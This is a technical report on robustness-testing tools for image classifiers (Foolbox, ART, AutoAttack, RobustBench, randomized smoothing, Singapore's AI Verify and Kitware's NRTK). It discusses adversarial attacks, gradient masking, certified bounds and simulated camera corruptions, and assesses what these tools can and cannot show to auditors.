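NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* page describes a later addition, the security curve, which runs PGD and checks for gradient masking, a condition in which the gradient misleads the attack. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page lists support for recent YOLO object detectors and the GREAT Score, which uses generative models to estimate robustness. The same release removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, so an auditor repeating an old test on either framework needs an older version of ART.

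According to its documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides tools to "evaluate, defend, certify and verify" models. "Certify" here means to give a mathematical guarantee. For neural networks, the main certification method in version 1.0.0 is randomized smoothing, which gives a guarantee for one image at a time.

### Releases and upkeep

Foolbox has nearly stopped changing. PyUp dates its latest release, 3.3.4, to 4 March 2024, and the developers list PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, as the version they test with. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms counted no commits, new issues or proposed changes over the past year, although it recorded a push to the repository in December 2025. People still downloaded the package nearly 14,000 times a month. Its attacks remain valid tests, but testers have to look elsewhere for newer ones and may need an old version of PyTorch to run Foolbox reliably.

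ART is better maintained than Foolbox, but its development has also slowed. According to pepy.tech, the latest version in June 2026 was still 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025. OpenTrain lists the last push as 12 December 2025. LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page rates the project active, with three maintainers and a median response time of 30 days.

ART also has security flaws that are especially relevant to auditors who might run it. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. An attacker who controls certain settings can run any code on the machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* describes a related flaw in how the same component loads model files, which lets a malicious model take over the computer that evaluates it.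 releasealert.dev lists a third flaw and gives all three a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaws affect versions up to 1.20.1. Because auditors load models that other people supply, it would be sensible for them to avoid that component and run the tests on an isolated machine.

### A failed attack proves nothing

The single FGSM step on the two-pixel picture failed even though a change within the budget ε would have altered the classifier's answer. A successful attack proves that such a change exists for that image, but a failed attack doesn't show whether none exists or the search missed it. Rauber and colleagues warn that failed searches can easily mislead people into believing a model is robust. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds.

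Even a successful attack needs a quick check, because rounding can undo its effect. The attack may set a pixel to 131.3 grey levels, but an ordinary picture file holds only whole numbers. Maho and colleagues count only rounded images. An auditor can save the attacked picture, load it again and confirm that the model still gets it wrong.

Gradient masking is the best-known reason that an attack can fail against a model that is still vulnerable. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels before the network sees it, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A change that pushes many pixels over a rounding threshold can still alter the answer. ART includes a defence of this kind, called feature squeezing. Foolbox can get around it by combining the defended model's answers with another model's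 gradients. Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because they don't use gradients.

Researchers have repeatedly mistaken gradient masking for robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) traces this mistake through a decade of work. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, an early method that trained one network on another's outputs. Athalye and colleagues then at least partly broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference by working around obscured gradients. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues did the same to diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Earlier testers had computed its gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness. Also in 2025, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a respected training method, masks gradients under some settings.

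### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the limits of a fixed suite

Part of the problem was that people who proposed a defence also chose and tuned the attacks against it. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, removed most of that freedom by combining four attacks that need no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, applies random square-shaped changes without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, in Talluri's account, found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

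RobustBench turned the method into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, attacks may usually change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. Talluri took ten models from this leaderboard with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 71.07%, so even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the images under attack.

AutoAttack is a much better minimum test than a developer's own selection of attacks, but a model that passes it can still fail against a different attack. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which was stronger than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. He classes the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as high-risk, because new attacks routinely find weaknesses missed by suites that had seemed sufficient. A leaderboard score is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy as of a certain date.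 An audit that relies on one should report the attacks, their versions and the budget, and somebody should repeat the test when better attacks appear.

How a suite measures distance matters as much as its age. A model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot. The ℓ∞ distance in the RobustBench test is the largest single change, ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the whole change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes. A 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues covered 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths, and accuracy under the worst attack fell below that of random guessing.

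Talluri built his own open-source framework, also called AUTO-ART, to look for such gaps. Across his ten models, accuracy averaged over several distance measures was 12.3 points lower than the ℓ∞ score, and accuracy under the worst measure was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks reduced accuracy the most. His abstract presents 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in his results that gap is 11.2 points. The size of the drop also depends on the budget for each distance, and there is no natural way to choose an ℓ1 budget as severe as 8 grey levels. A diagram in the paper gives an example of a model that passes a 40% threshold on the standard test and fails under the broader one, but subtracting 23.5 points from its 70.69% would leave about 47%, which is still a pass.

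AUTO-ART also screens models before it runs the slow attacks. One check averages the length of the loss gradient over the test images and flags masking when the average is above 0.1. The full screening caught 11 of 12 setups with known masking, but the sample is small (95% confidence interval 64% to 100%), and Talluri chose the threshold to perform well on those same setups. The gradient check would miss the rounding defence described above, whose gradients are close to zero. Detecting it would depend on two further checks, one of which compares attacks with and without gradients.

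These results all come from a single-author preprint that tested ten models on tiny images, so the exact figures deserve little weight. AutoAttack exposed the same weakness in earlier tests, so the argument against treating a fixed suite as proof doesn't depend on these figures.

### Randomized smoothing as a guarantee

Failed attacks cannot establish robustness, but a mathematical proof can, at least within a small distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed that randomized smoothing is a practical way to obtain such a proof for large networks. It replaces the original classifier with a vote. The program adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

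Let pA be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 2.33 standard deviations above the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

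The formula has a geometric explanation. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the classifier answers "car" for 99% of it. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud, which does the most harm if the "car" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With 1% of the cloud beyond it, that boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.58, from the cloud's centre. A shorter shift leaves more than half the cloud on the "car" side, so "car" still wins the vote. Any other shape of boundary does less harm, so the result holds for every attack that shifts the image by less than 0.58.

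The program estimates pA from a limited number of copies, which adds a small chance of error. Talluri's framework uses 100 or 1,000 copies and allows an error probability of 0.1% or 1%. With 100 copies and an error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is at least 0.933, which limits R to about 0.38. Showing that pA is at least 0.99 takes a unanimous vote of nearly 700 copies. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so a manufacturer that relies on it must run the vote in the product, with hundreds of classifications for each camera frame. The underlying network also has to recognise objects under noise of σ = 0.25, which is almost as strong as severity 4 in ImageNet-C.

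### Less than half a grey level

Talluri presents certified distances like R as quantitative evidence for submissions under the EU's AI Act. Their safety value depends on which real changes fall within them. A slight change in overall brightness is one of the mildest disturbances to a camera image.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value rises by δ, the length of the change is

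√(150,528 × δ²) ≈ 388δ

Setting this equal to 0.58 gives δ ≈ 0.0015. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the guarantee covers a brightness shift of about 0.38 of a level. The smallest uniform shift an ordinary picture file can store is one full level, so the guarantee covers no uniform brightness change in such a file.

A larger σ doesn't solve the problem. Covering a brightness shift of 10% of the range would take an R of 38.8. With the same pA and pB, σ would have to be about 17 times the full range from black to white, and that much noise would destroy the picture. The problem is worse at higher resolution because the length of the shift grows with the square root of the number of values. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture, the original R covers a shift of 2.7 grey levels.

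Yet 0.38 of a grey level is a respectable distance against an attacker, nearly four times the change that halved the accuracy of a standard ResNet50, in the units that Maho and colleagues use. Natural disturbances usually move an image much farther. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, at σ = 0.08, moves a 224-pixel image by a length of about 31, more than 50 times the certified distance. A small-distance guarantee can therefore support a claim about subtle tampering, but it is nearly irrelevant to a claim about dusk, fog or glare. The classifier may still handle those conditions well.

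A much simpler test works better for uniform brightness. The shift is a single number, and a picture with 256 grey levels allows at most 510 shifts other than zero. A tester can try them all and find exactly which shifts change the classifier's answer for that picture. Real lighting also casts shadows and reflections, which a single number can't describe. But varying a few physically meaningful quantities, rather than every pixel independently, also works with formal verification, in which software proves a property of the network itself. DeepCert does this for changes such as haze.

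## AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit

AI Verify, from Singapore, produces a report for other people to read, so it is closer in form to an audit than Foolbox and ART, which produce scores for the person who runs them. It combines technical tests with a checklist about how a company builds and manages its AI system. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it in May 2022 and released the code in June 2023. IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that develops the tools with outside contributors.

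AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 11 principles, including safety, robustness, fairness and human oversight. It defines a robust system as one that resists deliberate attacks and copes with unexpected input, and a safe system as one that does not harm people, especially physically. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the report templates contain technical tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. The toolkit assesses safety only through the checklist, so anyone who uses a robustness score as evidence of safety has to justify that link themselves.

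### Nineteen corruptions, 95 scores

The image corruption toolbox resembles ImageNet-C. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* lists 19 functions in four groups:

| Group | Functions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General | Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise | 3 |
| Blur | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion, zoom | 6 |
| Digital | Brightness up and down, contrast up and down, compression, random tilt, saturation | 7 |
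| Environmental | Rain, fog, snow | 3 |

Poisson noise is another name for ImageNet-C's shot noise, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels white or black. The program applies each function at five severity levels and calculates the model's accuracy each time, which gives 95 scores in addition to the score on the original images.

The list fills some gaps in ImageNet-C. It includes darkening as well as brightening, and it separates horizontal from vertical motion blur, which is useful for a camera that mostly pans sideways. The toolbox also reports each accuracy separately instead of merging them into a single score like the mCE.

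The number of functions has since changed to 20, because version 2.2.0 of the digital group, described in AI Verify's *aiverify-digital-corruptions*, has separate functions for raising and lowering saturation. Running all 20 at five levels gives 100 figures.

Testers can also run selected functions and set their own strengths, for instance to match the noise measured on a particular camera. But this lets a developer choose mild settings or leave out a function that the model handles badly. The settings also lack physical units. The example in AI Verify's *aiverify-environment-corruptions* sets snow intensity to 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 without relating those numbers to snowfall or visibility.

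Version 2.0 of the toolkit uses the Albumentations library for its corruptions, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction*. Albumentations' *RandomFog* describes a fog effect that overlays semi-transparent circles and ignores distance, and recommends another, AtmosphericFog, for fog that depends on distance. Real fog hides a car 100 metres away much more than one 10 metres away. AI Verify's package page lists its function only as "fog", so anyone testing a road camera would need to check the code to find out which effect it applies.

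### The boundary attack

AI Verify's separate robustness toolbox searches for adversarial perturbations with a boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the attack first adds enough salt-and-pepper noise to make the model get the image wrong, then reduces the noise while keeping the answer wrong. The attack aims to find the smallest change that alters the answer, as in Foolbox's ρ(x).

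The two-pixel picture used earlier to compare FGSM and PGD shows how this works. Both pixels start at 0.50, and the classifier answers "car" while its margin is above zero. Suppose the noise happens to turn both pixels white, a change of 0.50 each. A simplified attack then halves the change until the answer returns to "car", and after that tries values in between:

| Change to both pixels | Margin | Answer | Next step |
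|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | −2.28 | Not car | Halve the change |
| 0.250 | −0.58 | Not car | Halve it again |
| 0.125 | −0.11 | Not car | Halve it again |
| 0.063 | 0.04 | Car | Too small, so go halfway back |
| 0.094 | −0.03 | Not car | Keep this and continue between 0.063 and 0.094 |

The search converges on 0.082, the smallest change that works for this picture, without using a gradient or a probability. On a real photograph, a straight line back to the original rarely leads to the nearest misclassified image, so the full attack also makes small random sideways moves and keeps those that leave the answer wrong.

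The useful result of such a search is the size of the change, but the documented output does not include it. The output contains only the accuracy on the original images, the accuracy on the perturbed images, the number of perturbed images and the number of failed attempts. This is a serious weakness because the attack keeps only images that the model gets wrong. If one classifier fails after a change of 2 grey levels per pixel and another only after 40, both score 0% on the perturbed images as long as the attack succeeds on every image. A score above zero may mean only that some searches failed. Unless the program applies a size limit that the documentation leaves out, an auditor can learn little from the accuracy on perturbed images and should measure how much the saved images differ from the originals.

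The documentation is also inconsistent about which type of data the boundary attack is for. The *Robustness Toolbox* page describes it as mainly for images and advises caution with tabular data, for which it "is not well-tested". *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists it as a test for tabular data and the corruption toolbox as the test for images. The AI Verify Foundation's tutorial for its standard classification report requires the boundary attack, runs it on tabular data and does not list the corruption toolbox among the required tests. A company with an image classifier should therefore check that its report includes the corruption results.

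### From upload to report

To test a road-scene classifier with AI Verify, for example, a company supplies the model, a folder of JPEG or PNG images, and a table of file names and correct labels. For a custom PyTorch or TensorFlow model, it also writes a short `predict` function that opens the image files and returns the model's predictions. The company can run the tests from the command line or through a web portal on its own computers.

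AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* gives simple steps for command-line use. The program writes `results.json` and some images to an output folder, which the user compresses and uploads to the portal. The user then creates a project, picks a report template, selects the model, test results and completed checklists, and prints the report. For corruptions, the report can include line charts of accuracy against severity, sample images at each level, an explanation of the charts and recommendations.

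The `predict` function can change how severe the test is. It receives image files that the toolbox has already corrupted, and AI Verify's example shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise. If every block of 4 by 4 pixels is averaged into one, independent noise with σ = 0.20 drops to about 0.05. Shrinking the images after corrupting them is realistic if the product shrinks its camera images in the same way. But the same severity level will be much milder for a large photograph than for a small one, so the report should state the original image size.

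For each corruption, the published output format lists only the group, the function, the accuracies and information for displaying sample images. An auditor would need several other things:

| Missing from the documented format | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of test images | 90% could mean 9 out of 10 or 9,000 out of 10,000 |
| Confidence interval | It shows how far chance could have moved the score |
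| Pass threshold | Without one, 85% is neither good nor bad |
| Results for each class | High overall accuracy can hide missed cars |
| Operating conditions | Fog at level 3 may be thinner or thicker than fog on the route |
| Software version | Another version may apply different corruptions |

The documentation for the toolbox's first version describes this format. Newer versions may record more, so an auditor should check the actual file. The auditor can also work around some of the gaps. For example, if the test set contains only cars, the toolbox's accuracy figure is the share of cars recognised.

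AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Stock Reports* lists a building block for describing the use case and the model in the standard report. A company could state its operating conditions there, but it would still have to explain how the severity levels relate to those conditions.

Each group of corruptions is a separate package with its own version number. The documented releases range from 2.0.0 for blur to 2.2.1 for noise and weather, so citing "AI Verify 2" does not identify the code behind a result. The recorded seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, may also not be enough to repeat a test exactly. The documentation describes the seed as a way to select the sample images for display and does not mention whether it also fixes the random noise.

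### What the checklist adds

The process checks cover whether the company has done anything about a problem, such as a classifier failing in fog, that a corruption test can only reveal. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes that should lead to them, and documents that serve as evidence. Under transparency, for example, one check is whether the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

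AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks across 11 principles, including 17 for safety, 10 for robustness and 10 for reproducibility. *AIVT 2.0 Features* gives a count of 85 for the toolkit, so two companies that both report a complete checklist may have answered different sets of questions.

For a safety audit, the tests and the checklist are most useful together. If accuracy collapses in heavy fog, the safety documents should explain how the car detects this and slows down. The toolkit does not require this explanation. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* promotes a workflow in which developers and compliance teams work independently before combining their results. That saves time, but a compliance officer could finish the safety checks without seeing the fog results. An auditor should check whether the documents address the measured failures.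 If they don't, a complete checklist is weak evidence that the company has dealt with those failures.

### Checking a company's own claims

MCI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), a joint press release from Singapore's communications ministry and the two founding bodies, warns that testing does not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* repeats the warning. The press release says the toolkit is meant to validate developers' claims about their systems, and the ministry later told parliament that the framework is voluntary.

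This purpose partly resolves the complaint about the missing pass threshold. If a company claims that its classifier stays 90% accurate at a stated level of fog, the toolbox can test the classifier against that figure. But the company chooses the figure, and a classifier can meet a modest one and still be too unreliable to control a car's brakes. Somebody has to derive the required accuracy from the risk before the test can support a safety argument.

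The press release presents self-testing as a way for companies to protect commercial interests while reporting results on a common basis. Companies can test without handing their models or data to an outsider, which probably makes them more willing to test. But the testing is not independent, because the company being assessed can choose the images, the corruptions, their strengths and the charts that appear in the report. It could run all 20 functions and report only the favorable results.

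The AI Verify Foundation also invites external auditors to use the framework, and they can repeat a company's tests because the code is open source. For a useful independent check, an auditor would start with the raw results, the exact commands and the package versions, then rerun the tests on labelled images that the developer has never seen. Reading the finished report is a much weaker check, since it can't reveal tests that the company left out.

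### Use on images and recent changes

Public examples of AI Verify on real image classifiers are scarce. The sample commands for the corruption packages use Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and the file names suggest a set of only ten. Ten images are enough to check that the software runs, but not to judge a model, because one mistake changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points. The AI Verify Foundation's 71-page *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a credit-risk model from a company called "ABC", and the official tutorial uses mock credit data. None of these examples shows how an auditor would judge a classifier in a car or a hospital.

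The image tools improved in 2025, when version 2.0 added support for custom PyTorch models and a rebuilt corruption toolbox. piwheels' *aiverify-digital-corruptions* dates the first full 2.0 release of the digital package to 17 April 2025 and version 2.2.0 to 2 November. Between those dates, Albumentations split into a frozen version and a maintained successor, so a test record should also state which one the tester installed.

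Much of the newer work concerns generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing a label. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, begun by the Foundation and IMDA in February 2025, that paired companies using such systems with specialist testers. That May, the Foundation extended its framework to generative AI. MDDI, the ministry now responsible for digital policy, said in a 2026 parliamentary reply that testing standards for AI risks were still developing.

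Singapore has also started to address the shortage of qualified outside testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the Foundation will accredit testing firms under a programme announced on 18 May. Jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system to bypass its safeguards, has little to do with image perturbations such as fog on a camera lens, but the Foundation wants the firms to assess systems in fields as varied as healthcare and finance. Accreditation would apply to the testing firm, not to the products it tests. A manufacturer that hired such a firm would get a more independent test, but would still have to specify what its classifier must recognise and under which conditions.

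## The Natural Robustness Toolkit

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) lets a tester describe a camera by its focal length in metres and pixel spacing in micrometres, whereas AI Verify's example sets snow intensity to 2.0 without relating that number to real snow. The software company Kitware develops NRTK under a contract with the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that builds tools for testing AI systems. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* traces the toolkit to earlier research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on how human and machine vision correlate. Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* recommends the toolkit particularly for satellite and aerial images, where engineers can test a camera in software before anyone builds it.

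### From a lens to a blurred picture

The toolkit's physics comes from pyBSM, a separate open-source package that LeMaster and Eismann (2017) introduced for modelling imaging systems. pyBSM divides image formation into the scene, the atmosphere, the optics, and the sensor with its electronics. The tester enters the camera's properties and the viewing conditions, and the program calculates the blur and noise they would produce.

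Kitware's *NRTK End-to-End Overview* works through a camera on an aircraft 9,000 metres above a tank. Its pixels are 8 micrometres apart and its focal length is 4 metres. The amount of ground that each pixel covers follows from simple geometry:

ground per pixel = pixel spacing × distance / focal length = 0.000008 × 9,000 / 4 = 0.018 metres

The tutorial then shortens the lens. For a tank 3.19 metres wide, the formula gives these results:

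| Focal length | Ground per pixel | Pixels across the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.8 cm | 177 |
| 3 m | 2.4 cm | 133 |
| 2 m | 3.6 cm | 89 |
| 1 m | 7.2 cm | 44 |

In the original photograph the tank is about 165 pixels wide, so the 4-metre lens requires slightly more detail than the photograph contains, and the software cannot add it. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* notes that each source of blur can only degrade an image, so a tester needs source pictures at least as sharp as those from the camera under test.

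The aperture, the opening that lets in light, sets another limit. Light spreads as it passes through, smearing each point on the ground over a width of roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the aperture's diameter. For this camera's 27.5-centimetre aperture and light of 0.58 micrometres, that is about 1.9 centimetres. A wider lens would reduce this smear, but a longer one would not.

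To combine the sources of blur, pyBSM uses optical transfer functions. Each one gives the share of contrast that survives at a given fineness of detail, u:

H(u) = H_atmosphere(u) × H_optics(u) × H_vibration(u) × H_sensor(u)

If the four shares for a pattern of fine stripes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the stripes keep about 52% of their contrast. Coarser patterns keep more. The calculation applies the same blur across the whole picture, which suits images taken from high above, where everything is about equally far from the camera. It suits road cameras less well because air turbulence, for example, blurs a distant car more than a near one.

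Camera noise depends on the light in the scene, unlike ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. A pixel that collects N electrons varies randomly by about √N, and the electronics add a fixed amount, which the tutorial sets at 25 electrons. Ignoring smaller sources, the total is √(N + 25²). The brightest pixels in the tutorial's camera collect up to 57,600 electrons, which makes the noise about 0.4% of the signal. With a hundredth of the light, the noise is about 6% of the signal.

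The result is only as accurate as the settings. Several of the tutorial's values are marked "guess" in the code comments. Its text also gives the pixel spacing as 8 millimetres, which is a thousand times too large. With that figure, each simulated pixel would cover 18 metres of ground, and the tank would be smaller than a single pixel.

Kitware's *v1.0.0* lists 27 perturbations, of which only eight are optical. Twelve are ordinary changes such as Gaussian blur, noise and brightness. Four move, crop, rotate or resize the image, two imitate haze and water droplets, and one experimental option uses an image generator. A wrapper also gives access to the effects in the Albumentations library.

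Physical units are useful for vibration because an engineer can measure the shaking on the camera's mount. Kitware's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* specifies the shaking as an angle, from 0.0003 radians for light jitter to 0.001 for heavy. If each pixel covers 0.0005 radians, heavy jitter has a standard deviation of two pixels.

### A sweep over pixel spacing

A parameter sweep repeats the same test while changing one setting. Kitware's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* runs one on a drone photograph of a street, using YOLO11n, a small object detector that draws a box around each object and labels it. NRTK can test classifiers in the same way.

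The original camera's settings are unknown, so the tutorial estimates them. People in the picture are about 58 pixels tall. The tutorial assumes they are 1.7 metres tall, so each pixel covers 2.9 centimetres, and it sets the drone's altitude at 75 metres. On the unaltered picture, the detector finds 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle.

The program then simulates 30 different pixel spacings from 20 to 200 micrometres, runs the detector on each version, and compares the new boxes with the original ones. Two boxes match if their labels agree and the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. The score, mean average precision (mAP), combines missed objects and false alarms for each class, then averages the classes. It starts at 1.0 and generally falls as the pixels move apart. The score for people stays at about 0.5 through almost the whole range, while the detector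 still finds the motorcycle after small changes but then misses it entirely. At the widest spacings, the detector starts to report buses and traffic lights that it had not found before.

Auditors should read this curve with care because, like ImageNet-P, it measures agreement with the detector's earlier answers, so cars the detector missed in the original picture don't lower the score. The averaging also gives the single motorcycle as much weight as all 15 cars combined. Losing the motorcycle lowers the score by 25 points out of 100, while losing one car lowers it by about 2.

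A subtler problem is that the code moves the pixels apart without widening the light-sensitive part of each one, although according to a comment in the same code, the spacing and this width are assumed to be equal. The simulated sensor therefore has gaps between its pixels that grow with the spacing. A real sensor with larger pixels would average the light over a wider area and produce a different picture.

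A second sweep in the same tutorial varies the bit depth, which determines how many brightness levels the sensor can record. Scores drop noticeably when the bit depth falls below 9 or 10, even though the source photograph is a JPEG, which stores only 8 bits per colour. This is probably because the simulated scene fills only part of the sensor's range, in which case the threshold would move if the guessed settings changed.

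MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) defines a common format for the model, data set, perturbation and score in such a test, and a single `evaluate` function runs them together. Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes NRTK as the part that alters the images and MAITE as the standard interface for measuring performance. Once an engineer has wrapped a model in this format, they can switch from vibration to haze by replacing only the perturbation. An auditor could keep the developer's set-up and substitute correctly labelled images that the developer has never seen. The correct labels would also allow the test to measure accuracy instead of agreement.

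checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, for another tool that runs NRTK through MAITE, warns that sweeps grow quickly. Three settings with five values each take 125 passes over the whole data set. That tool also saves only the scores and discards the perturbed images. An auditor needs those images to check that the perturbation was label-preserving, so a developer should save at least a sample at each strength.

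Kitware's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* sensibly advises treating a sudden drop in a curve as more concerning than a gradual decline, since a small change in conditions near the drop could cause many failures. Like the Confiance.ai procedure, it has engineers set the acceptable loss in advance, because a 2% drop may be trivial for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats.

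### Eight risks with a perturbation, twelve without

Kitware is unusually open about coverage. Kitware's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* describes 20 things that can go wrong for a vision system in use, and names an NRTK perturbation for eight of them:

| Group | With a perturbation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Extreme illumination | Shadows, glare, night mode |
| Viewpoint | – | Angles missing from the training data |
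| Environment | Mist, fog and snow; water droplets on the lens | Dirt on the lens, clouds |
| Optics | Vibration, defocus, sensor noise, turbulence, radial distortion | – |
| Data | – | Wrong metadata, metadata printed over the picture, video compression faults, video failures, unstable frame rates, sudden changes of view |

Eight out of 20 is a poor measure of coverage for any one product, because different risks matter to different systems. Clouds are irrelevant to a road camera, and a classifier that handles single photographs has no frame rate. But shadows, glare, dirt and night mode all affect a car's camera, and a developer who ran every perturbation in the first column would still have no result for driving towards a low sun. The Albumentations wrapper can partly fill that gap by adding a lens flare. Brightness settings can darken a picture, but they don't imitate a camera that switches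 to black and white at night.

A perturbation may also only roughly match the risk it is named after. One haze function represents mist, fog and snow, and its strength is a number with no unit. In the webinar *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) varied that number from 0 to 2.7 on the same drone photograph. The mAP fell almost linearly and reached zero at about 2.5. They suggest writing in a test report that operation above 1.5 would need countermeasures or further training. Drivers and drone pilots cannot measure a haze factor, so someone would first have to use a physical model of fog to relate it to visibility in metres.

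The webinar's explanation of the result doesn't match its code either. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say objects near the bottom of the frame survived because a depth map thickens the haze towards the horizon, but the published sweep never passes a depth map to the function. Without one, NRTK treats the scene as a flat plane. Those objects may have survived longer because they look larger.

The webinar's water-droplet sweep covered 15 amounts, from none to 275 drops. The curve was less smooth because a drop over a car does more harm than one over empty road. The sweep used one random seed, and RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating it with several. A safety requirement about rain would need the spread of those results as well as their average.

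### What Kitware has validated

Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026), last updated on 26 February, sets out which properties of the toolkit its developers have checked:

| Property | Status | Basis or current work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithms | Verified | Automated software tests |
| Reproducibility | Verified | The same output from the same seed |
| Valid parameters | Verified | Checks of ranges and units |
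| Work with other tools | Verified | MAITE compliance, tests with two other JATIC tools |
| Operational realism | In progress | Collecting really degraded images for comparison |
| Coverage of domains | In progress | Aerial, maritime, overhead, road and long-range biometric images |
| Coverage of image types | In progress | Still images first, then video |
| Real-world benchmarks | In progress | Two public data sets and some non-public ones |
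| Independent validation | In progress | Three conferences in March and April 2026 |

The verified rows concern the software. They give an auditor good reason to believe that a jitter setting of 0.0005 radians produces the blur the formula prescribes, and will still do so next year. The work on operational realism was unfinished, so it had not established whether a picture taken by a camera shaking by that angle affects a classifier in the same way as the simulated blur.

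Kitware recommends NRTK for early screening, finding possible weaknesses and comparing models. For safety-critical systems and final deployment decisions, it tells users to add data that represent the actual mission. It lists three uses as not appropriate: as the only source of validation, for precise predictions of real-world performance, and for "Regulatory certification or compliance". The webinar, held seven weeks after that update, describes its audience as engineers "responsible for certifying" a detector before it ships on a drone. If "certifying" means formal certification, this conflicts with Kitware's own guidance.

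The validation also looks less independent on inspection. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) announces one of the three conference talks, on maritime detection, at a US Navy workshop on 5 March. The speaker was from Kitware, and the authors include both of NRTK's current maintainers. The talk was given in a restricted session and used data that Kitware lists as non-public, and the public abstract contains no results. Conference review is useful, but an outside auditor cannot inspect this evidence or repeat the test.

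Kitware promises to update its validation page every quarter. It issued one edition, *Validation and Trust* (2025), in November and another three months later, in February. The copy that Kitware supplies with release 1.0.4 still has the February date and the same list of unfinished work. That list includes a comparison, planned for March 2026, of simulated long-range images of people with real ones taken under known atmospheric conditions. An auditor should ask Kitware for the result before relying on the optical simulations.

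The toolkit has passed one outside assessment, in which release 1.0.3 met the requirements of JATIC Maturity Level I. That grade applies only to the software, not to classifiers tested with it.

### Fog, then blur, then noise

Real disturbances can occur together, as when fog, vibration and noise affect the same frame from a road camera on a wet evening. NRTK can apply perturbations in sequence, but Kitware warns that this may not reproduce the effect of simultaneous disturbances.

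The order of the perturbations alone can change the result. In a real camera, the air and the lens blur the light before the sensor adds noise. Suppose a tester instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and then blurs the picture by averaging each block of 3 × 3 pixels. The averaging removes much of the noise, as shrinking the image does in AI Verify's example, and leaves 0.033. Blurring first would keep the noise at 0.10, so a classifier that is sensitive to noise could pass the tester's version and fail a test in the correct order.

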